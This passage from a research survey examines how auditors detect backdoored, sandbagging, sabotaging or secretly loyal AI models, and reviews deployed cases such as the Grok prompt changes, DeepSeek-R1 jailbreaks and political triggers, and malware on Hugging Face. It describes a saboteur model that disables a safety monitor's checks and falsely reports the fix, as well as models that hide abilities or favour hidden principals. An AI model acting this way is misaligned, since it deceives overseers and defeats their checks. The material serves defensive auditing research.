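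Other tools distracted the agent. Petri holds many test conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. Agents that read its summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these runs tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

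The agents could also misread good evidence. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

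Tools helped most when their output suggested a comparison that the agent could then make itself. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through ordinary conversation. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and it identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training.

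A test designer should therefore evaluate a tool together with the person or agent who will use it. For example, an auditor who reads only the first five clues from a scanner will miss the right one if it is ranked tenth.

### Clean models that look suspicious

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team five models. Three were benign, and a red team had trained the other two to sandbag, or hide an ability, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team had also given models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

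The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. It then had up to 80 more hours, when it could also train the models, and got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

The most useful technique was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models as well, so an auditor can't easily tell whether an improvement means that the model was sandbagging. That ambiguity is acceptable to an owner who only wants to remove sandbagging.

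The red team's effort made a large difference. In an earlier practice game, the red team hardly tried to deceive the blue team, which mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and trying prompts but still missed one sandbagging model.

### Anthropic's test of its pre-release audit

Anthropic audits new Claude models before release, partly because it uses them to help build the next ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lightweight version of this audit on five modified copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were saboteurs that deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when working for Anthropic. The other two were benign. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

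Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher then had two hours to classify the models. The researcher got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It edited the monitor to stop checking for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed.

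Petri alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its overall report and average scores did not distinguish the other two from the benign models. Some of their conversations contained clear sabotage and usually scored high, but these barely affected the averages because there were thousands of others, many with milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A tamper check that reports only an average could miss sabotage in the same way.

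Five models are too few to establish error rates. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the two benign models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably notice if current Claude models were overtly sabotaging Anthropic. The result supports that modest claim, though passing this test is only a minimum requirement for a useful audit. It is much weaker evidence about tampering, because an attacker would normally try to hide the behaviour. A model might behave well whenever a conversation looked like a test, or make only errors that resemble honest mistakes. To catch such errors, auditors would have to compare average performance over many tasks,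 which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do well.

The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the benign models misbehaved more than publicly released Claude models, which made them harder to recognise as benign.

### Narrow secret loyalties

Auditors did far worse against the secretly loyal models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. These models encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seems inclined towards such acts. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that were about that politician and had a user with extreme intentions. It appeared in no more than 2.5% of conversations about that politician where the user's intentions were not extreme, and in no more than 1% of conversations about other politicians.

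Lamerton and Roger compared five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level they used five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and having the model write the user's messages. They collected 30 responses per technique, or 150 for each model at each level. The table shows the share of responses that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
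|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | What activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

These low percentages are shares of responses, not of models. At level 4, each set of 150 responses included between five and nine that gave the loyalty away. A tester needs only one, but recognising it is difficult because models often invent secret loyalties when an auditor asks leading questions. An AI judge that had a full description of the real loyalty was still wrong about a third of the responses it flagged, and the researchers removed those errors by hand. An auditor who didn't know the real loyalty could not have done that so reliably.

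Petri also had trouble distinguishing the loyal models from the unmodified originals, giving them similar scores at the first four levels. At level 5, the researchers read 20 conversations with each model and saw the expected behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. They also saw it in 70% of conversations with the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, which often went along with extreme requests regardless of who benefited. Without that comparison, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that an unmodified model had been tampered with.

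Comparing results across politicians is a better test. When auditors of the 7-billion-parameter model knew what activated the loyalty, 18% of responses showed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four others. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible combination of principal and activating condition, but warn that this would take too many conversations to be practical. Testing 200 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 80,000 conversations.

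Inspecting the training data was much more effective. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
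| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who read every conversation with the top rating would have found a poisoned one by the seventh at the latest. In a post about the same study, the researchers point out that there is no innocent reason for training data to include practical advice on political violence, so one such example should be enough to start a full investigation.

This success depended on how common and blatant the poisoned conversations were. Two clean conversations in each sample also got the top rating, a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, a dataset of a million conversations would leave a reviewer with about 20,000 clean ones to read. If only a few hundred were poisoned, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the reviewer could easily give up before finding one. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can design training data to look harmless, as the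 Phantom Transfer attack did.

### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. A customer can misuse this service to remove the model's safeguards, so the company needs to check the modified model for tampering. The company has an advantage over most testers because it holds the training data, the original model and the modified one.

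In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent rated each fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five benign jobs, auditing each 20 times. The training examples in the attacks looked harmless individually, so ordinary content filters did not catch them.

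The agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when it could use every tool. The table shows how the detection rate varied with the tools available.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Those two, plus a harm benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
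| Those three, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| Those four, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Questions alone were nearly useless, because most of the modified models behaved well until someone used the right form of prompt. The agent learned that form from the training data. In one case, the model had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to send a harmful question to both the original and the modified model. The original gave a confused reply, but the modified model answered the question.

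The last two rows of the table give reason for caution about the headline figure. Without the ability to run code, the agent's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, yet the AUROC was the same, and at a 5% false positive rate the two versions detected almost equal shares of attacks. A 1% rate allows only one false alarm in the 100 benign audits, so one or two unusually high scores can change the result completely. Those audits also covered only five benign jobs, too few to predict how often the agent would flag ordinary customers.

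Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A benign job that taught the model Kashmiri, a language with little training text, also made it fail to refuse some harmful requests. Egler and colleagues add that a skilled auditor can eventually get even a benign model to misbehave. More capable agents need clearer instructions on the difference between a weakness in the model and evidence of an attack.

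Repeating the audit improved detection. Using only the training data and questions, a single agent detected 5.6% of attacks. With the same access, a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits and could investigate further detected 49.4%, with no false positives. Egler and colleagues still say that attackers could often evade their system.

Access to training data made a large difference here, as it did in Anthropic's game and the secret loyalty experiments. Buyers without that access will probably get results closer to those of the auditors who could only ask questions.

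### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

The main objection to all these audits is that researchers planted the behaviours themselves, often with a small dataset about one subject. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. If real tampering is easier or harder to find, the measured success rates may not apply to it.

Planted behaviours are probably too easy to find. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of AuditBench. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," to continue, one of Anthropic's saboteur models wrote that it planned to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their training method caused this, so a real saboteur might not do the same.

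Researchers also make mistakes that reveal which models they modified. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the examples in the stronger concealment training wrongly ended with a message from the user. As a result, some models added invented user replies to their answers, and a check found such replies in 20% of the agent's transcripts. A detector could have scored well by noticing these replies, without learning anything about hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

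Careless training may also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The lens revealed planted behaviours better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). It may therefore miss planted behaviour in a damaged model, although a user might notice that the model's ordinary answers had become repetitive. A correlation across only 19 models doesn't establish that the damage made the behaviours harder to find.

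Taylor and colleagues give another reason why planted behaviours might be harder to detect. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but their sandbagging models had learned the behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it.

The objection matters less for tamper checks than for research on models that go wrong by accident, because a real attacker also plants a behaviour on purpose. Taylor and colleagues consider their direct training representative of a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. But a capable attacker may take more care than a researcher who needs dozens of test models, so success rates on planted behaviours are more likely to overestimate than underestimate success against real attackers.

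Researchers can reduce the problem by varying how they make their models. The average success rate on AuditBench ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method, which roughly indicates how misleading a result from one method could be. Wang and colleagues recommend also checking that a model organism has kept its general abilities and that its answers and activations still look natural.

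Another response is to try the same method on hidden behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method fine-tunes a model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, while changing only a small share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly more easily than one that doesn't.

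The researchers first tested five pairs of models, each made up of a model with a planted behaviour and a control. Ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to tell the two apart. When the researchers changed 5% of the parameters, the model with the planted behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control in every pair. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, even with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour.

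Kane and colleagues then tested a public Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their own test prompts had not triggered this behaviour, but other researchers had found prompts that did through a large automated search. After fine-tuning that changed 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as it did after full adapter training. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

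This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on planted behaviours can work on natural ones, but it comes from one method and very few public models. The tester also has to guess the behaviour, though not what activates it. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

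## Cases found in deployed and published models

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted a backdoor in a major AI model. People have found malicious programs packaged with models, unauthorised changes to a chatbot's instructions, and odd behaviour whose cause remains disputed.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, users noticed that it kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, and Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points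 (Newsday, 2025).

xAI confirmed this late the next day. An employee had changed Grok's system prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, so users had caught the change within a day. The new instruction "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and xAI wrote in a public post that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Somebody therefore made the change on purpose, but xAI's statement did not name the person or give a motive, a gap that Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out at the time.

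Users found the change quickly, partly because whoever made it seems to have implemented it badly. Golbeck thought the response was appearing far more often than intended. If Grok had given it only in conversations about South African politics, many users would probably have taken it for the model's ordinary opinion.

xAI had also blamed an employee in February 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In July, Grok produced a run of offensive posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To a user, the May and July incidents looked much alike. The difference between them lies in xAI's internal records, and the public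 has only the company's account of those. xAI did begin publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, so outsiders can now review at least that part of the system.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model appears to be Grok 4. In July 2025, soon after its release, users on X noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own.

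Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and the model answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, the model wrote a long comparison of both sides.

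Willison also got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained nothing about Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views as a guide for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction to the prompt that Grok should not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

"Systematically" is a strong word for a behaviour that appeared and disappeared with small changes in wording. The behaviour was also hardly secret, since anyone could expand the reasoning and read the search. But the case complicates test design, because a model might favour its owner without anyone having trained it to. A tester who recorded only the one-word answers would have missed the behaviour.

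### Jailbreak text and DeepSeek-R1

Banerjee and Aarne's main evidence that integrity attacks already happen is a case involving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. They write that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model by placing text in public code repositories. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and had collected some for more than 25 models.

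*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the original account of a prompt that referred to Pliny by name and switched off the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 in late January 2025. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's repository during training, because the prompt worked without a live internet connection. They linked the discovery to a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models. Nobody has shown whether or when DeepSeek collected the text, so the six months is not a measured delay.

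In the same weeks, Pliny also jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and some observers called this poisoned training data too. But Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions planted online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, the model reads hostile text while answering, so its weights need not contain anything unusual.

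To narrow down the cause in R1, a tester could run the downloaded weights offline and replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If the invented name worked equally well, the repository would probably be irrelevant. If only Pliny's name worked, R1 must have learned something about Pliny, though perhaps from news and forum posts. Pliny almost certainly intended to spread jailbreaks, but testers would need DeepSeek's training data, which is missing, to see whether it included the repository.

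### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Intent is much easier to establish when the harm is in ordinary code. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that downloaded the program had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

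HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository that became the site's top trending entry in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated those numbers. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script 13 days earlier.

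Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, searched for such attacks on a larger scale. Some file formats let a model run code as it loads, so their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in an isolated process and records the system calls it makes. They scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield flagged 41, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. One opened a connection that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. That model had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads.

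Four existing scanners each caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the rest may include demonstrations by other researchers. ModelShield cannot detect a learned backdoor, because a model that writes insecure code for certain customers makes the same requests to the operating system as one that writes good code. But a scan of the weights would have found nothing wrong with the fake Privacy Filter, because the malicious code was in the script.

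People still use models that carry security warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, and found 22.1% of them in the code of at least one open-source project. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. The recurring code patterns the study analysed showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from. The flags are weak evidence of malicious intent, since many concern file formats that could run malicious code.

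### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The most informative public case of suspicious behaviour in a model's weights also involves DeepSeek-R1. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words unrelated to a programming task would affect the security of the code R1 wrote, and published its results ten months after the model's release.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the design:

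1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography.
2. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version might say that the code was for a financial institution, another that the customer was based in Tibet.
3. They sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1's raw weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers.
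4. A language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained none of the extra words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every 100. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

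Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but the 27.2% for one selected prompt could easily be too high. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the prompt. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce an increase this large about 1.5% of the time, or about twice among 120 altered prompts, even if none of the words had any effect. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, because CrowdStrike used the same tasks throughout. CrowdStrike also found the effect with several related words, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases.

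The scoring model agreed with a human in 91% of cases on whether code was vulnerable. But the human checked only 85 answers, fewer than one for each version of the prompt, which is too few to show whether the scoring model was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. Removing words like "Tibet" before scoring would show whether it was.

CrowdStrike prefers to explain R1's behaviour as a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and R1 clearly learned some political limits. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Such training might have taught R1 negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its work for them. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave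 badly elsewhere.

**Deliberate planting.** CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The small size of the effect, eight extra flaws per 100 answers, doesn't rule out planting. A saboteur would presumably want more flaws than that, but the attacker in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario deliberately keeps the rate within the normal range.

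The US government had evaluated the same model two months earlier and reported nothing of this kind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

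Those findings are useful to a buyer, but none comes from a search for hidden triggers. The evaluation measured how well the models solved software problems. CrowdStrike instead kept the problem the same and changed the customer, so it could find an effect that an average over ordinary tasks would hide. NIST's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, likewise reported capability scores and a "CCP alignment score".

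### Why behaviour rarely proves intent

An observation is evidence of planting only to the extent that it is more likely under planting than under the innocent explanations. An attacker working for the Chinese state might well choose Tibet and Falun Gong as triggers, but careless censorship training would cause trouble with the same subjects. More tests of the same kind could measure R1's bias more precisely but would do little to show which explanation is right.

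The same difficulty applies to most of the other cases, and the clearest verdicts came from evidence other than the model's answers.

| Case | Evidence beyond the model's answers | Was there intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's account of a prompt change that bypassed review | Yes, but motive unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's account of a faulty update | No, according to xAI |
| Grok 4 and Musk's views | Visible reasoning and the system prompt | Probably not |
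| R1 and Pliny's jailbreaks | A public repository, but no training records | Pliny meant to spread jailbreaks; their effect on training is unproven |
| R1 and insecure code | R1's reasoning and Chinese regulations | Not established |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Readable malicious code | Yes |

Training records would be the most direct evidence about R1. If they contained examples that paired Tibetan customers with flawed code, the source of those examples would need to be explained. If they contained only political refusals, that would support the side-effect explanation. Access logs could then link a suspicious file or edit to a person, as xAI's investigation presumably did. Insiders may be able to alter both the records and the logs, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of training data.

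Earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) would show when the behaviour began. If R1's code for Tibetan customers got worse at the same stage as its political refusals appeared, that would suggest a common cause. It would be more suspicious if the code suddenly got worse after a small update that supposedly concerned only programming, and investigators would then know which data to read first.

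A very specific trigger can be strong evidence that somebody planted a behaviour, even without the developer's cooperation. Ordinary training is unlikely to make a model insert the same security flaw whenever it sees one particular string of 20 random characters. However, an automated search over millions of candidates can find natural trojans in a clean model, so a string found that way is much weaker evidence than one found in a company's logs. Some developers also plant harmless triggers as fingerprints, so the payload is better evidence than the trigger of whether somebody meant harm.

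### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

Most of the new backdoors in the news in 2026 were laboratory demonstrations. In November, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) described Lazarus, in which small changes to a model make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The next day, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents. This work shows that such attacks are feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used them against a major model.

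The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no model has been backdoored. Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and NIST's published findings on DeepSeek show that even a government evaluation may focus on other risks. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading commercial models. A company or intelligence agency that discovered a backdoor might keep it secret to protect its reputation or to watch the attacker. If it disclosed only the suspicious behaviour, the case could remain unresolved, like that of R1's insecure code.

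Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially saw a 20% chance that a state had backdoored at least one major model, and a 10% chance that such a backdoor would have been publicly confirmed by now. Hearing of no confirmed case should lower their estimate only to about 18%. The estimate would fall much further only if public confirmation were likely. At a 90% chance of confirmation, it would drop to about 2%.

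## Building a test suite for modifications nobody has described

Test designers have no confirmed attack on a major model to copy, and a list of known triggers goes out of date as soon as an attacker invents a new one. Attackers' aims change more slowly, and a modified model can serve an aim only when its work gives it an opportunity. Designers can therefore list those opportunities and test how the model behaves in each.

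An attacker who wants to get into the networks of a model's customers could make the model write flawed code, approve somebody else's flawed code or leak a password. A tester can check for all of these without knowing the trigger. Other attackers may want to steer purchases or slant political advice. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a more ambitious example, in which a model always works for one person and passes the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. It could do this during any task in which it helps to train its successor.

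A secret loyalty also has to favour somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this helps defenders, because they can look for favouritism towards specific principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* adds that there are few plausible principals and that a tester needs to catch a loyalty to each one only once. That seems right for governments and the heads of AI companies, but it is less convincing for a criminal group or an obscure supplier, which testers wouldn't think to check.

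### The coverage grid

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties along two axes. One is how broadly the behaviour activates, from a narrow trigger the attacker defined to the model's own assessment of each situation. The other is how freely the model acts, from one fixed action to any action it predicts would most help the party it is loyal to. Ordinary backdoors have a narrow trigger and a fixed action, so the grid covers them too, and a designer can use it for a whole test suite. The table adds a middle level of activation and gives one example and one test for each cell.

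| When it activates | What it does | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Fixed action | Writes flawed code for one named company | Set identical coding tasks for many customers and compare the rates of flaws |
| Narrow trigger | Model chooses | Serves whoever types a password | Scan for memorised text, then try each candidate in tasks that involve fake secrets |
| Certain situations | Fixed action | Recommends one supplier to government buyers | Swap the suppliers and the buyers in the same request |
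| Certain situations | Model chooses | Encourages extremists who would help one politician | Swap the politicians in conversations with many kinds of user |
| All the time | Fixed action | Repeats one government's account of a dispute | Ask about that dispute and similar ones elsewhere |
| All the time | Model chooses | Looks for any chance to help its principal | Set long tasks in which the principal would gain from bad work, and compare several companies' models |

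The grid makes gaps in the suite easy to see. A buyer would learn almost nothing about a broad loyalty from a suite with 50 tests for trigger phrases and none for the bottom row, even though the suite may look thorough.

The comparison in the last row relies on another argument from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, that different companies' models are unlikely to share the same loyalty. If three models choose one supplier and the suspect model chooses another, run by a friend of the suspect model's owner, the difference deserves a closer look. The argument is weaker if the models learned from the same poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a compromised model could pass a loyalty to its successors through the training text it writes. Companies sometimes train on the output of a rival's model, so a loyalty could spread between companies in the same way.

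Several of the tests swap one name for another and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model's loyalty to one politician shows in 18% of responses about that politician and 6% of responses about others, roughly as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 115 conversations per name. Testing 200 politicians at that level would produce about ten false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent them requires about 300 conversations per name, or 60,000 in total.

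Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples of when to show no loyalty, and it showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones politically similar to its principal. A tester who used only similar politicians as controls could miss much of the difference between how the model treats its principal and how it treats others, so the controls should include dissimilar politicians too.

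Swapping names also fails if the test doesn't include the condition that activates the modification. When an automated auditor knew the politician but not that condition, changing the name made no meaningful difference.

### Varying the prompts

Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor way to find the situation that triggers a modification. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which used models trained with 11 kinds of backdoor, this method revealed only one kind. All ten activations came from one model, in response to one prompt about lost credentials that happened to be close to the trigger.

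Prompts should therefore vary in the ways that real triggers might, including wording, language, the date, the user's identity, the tools available to the model and the turn in the conversation. A model may misbehave only after a certain year, for example, or only when it can run commands.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 10 tasks, 10 user identities, 5 languages, 4 dates, 3 sets of tools and 3 points in the conversation, there are 18,000 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values at least once. Here that takes at least 100 prompts, because there are 100 pairings of task and identity, and a good set of prompts need not be much larger. If a backdoor needs two conditions and both are among the values the designer listed, at least one prompt will meet both. Covering every set of three values takes at least 500 prompts.

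One prompt per pair is the minimum, since a backdoor may not activate every time. The tester also has to recognise the payload, and the trigger may involve something the designer never listed.

Inputs that resemble a trigger can help testers find backdoors whose triggers nobody has listed, though how much they help depends on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* planted a backdoor triggered by a citation of an internet standard (an RFC). In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, citations of other RFC sections activated the backdoor 92% of the time, while similar citations of other authorities activated it only 20% of the time. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, citations of other authorities activated it about half the time. A tester who tried a range of official-looking citations would have had a good chance of activating the backdoor in either model,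 but a much better chance in Llama.

### Signals that assume no particular behaviour

Every test in the grid requires somebody to imagine what the attacker wants, so a suite also needs measurements that reveal something unusual without specifying what it is. Activation-matched fine-tuning and the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations can both provide such measurements. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution can too, but it needs an input that activates the backdoor.

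These signals show the tester where to look. A strange result about military procurement, for instance, would be weak evidence of tampering on its own, but it could lead to new swap tests involving defence suppliers.

The method of Kane and colleagues falls between these general signals and a specific behavioural test, because it needs a list of suspected payloads but no trigger. In an experiment without a clean control, they took five models with different hidden behaviours and fine-tuned each on 450 blatant examples of each behaviour in turn. In four of the models, changing 5% of the parameters brought out the model's own behaviour about as strongly as full fine-tuning did, but this did not happen with the other behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was laziness, which meant completing only some of the items in a request. None of the five models learned laziness easily, including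 the one that already had it. The method can therefore miss a payload because of its form, even when that payload is on the tester's list.

Another approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the tester adds to the suspect model before asking about hidden behaviour. On AuditBench, the adapter identified hidden behaviours better than every other tool compared. The tester does not have to guess the behaviour in advance, but needs a large collection of modified models to train the adapter.

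### Choosing the controls

A suite's measured false positive rate depends on which clean models the designer includes. Unmodified public models are the easiest to recognize as clean. Buyers mostly encounter models that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of refusals for ordinary reasons, so the clean set should include plenty of those.

Some controls should be deliberately difficult. Egler and colleagues included a model fine-tuned on insecure code written for teaching. Its training data closely resembled that of their attack models, but it had not become generally harmful. A scanner that flags this control may be responding to the subject of the training data rather than to tampering.

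The team that plants the behaviours should also make the controls, with the same software and settings but no poison. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising how the planting team trains models.

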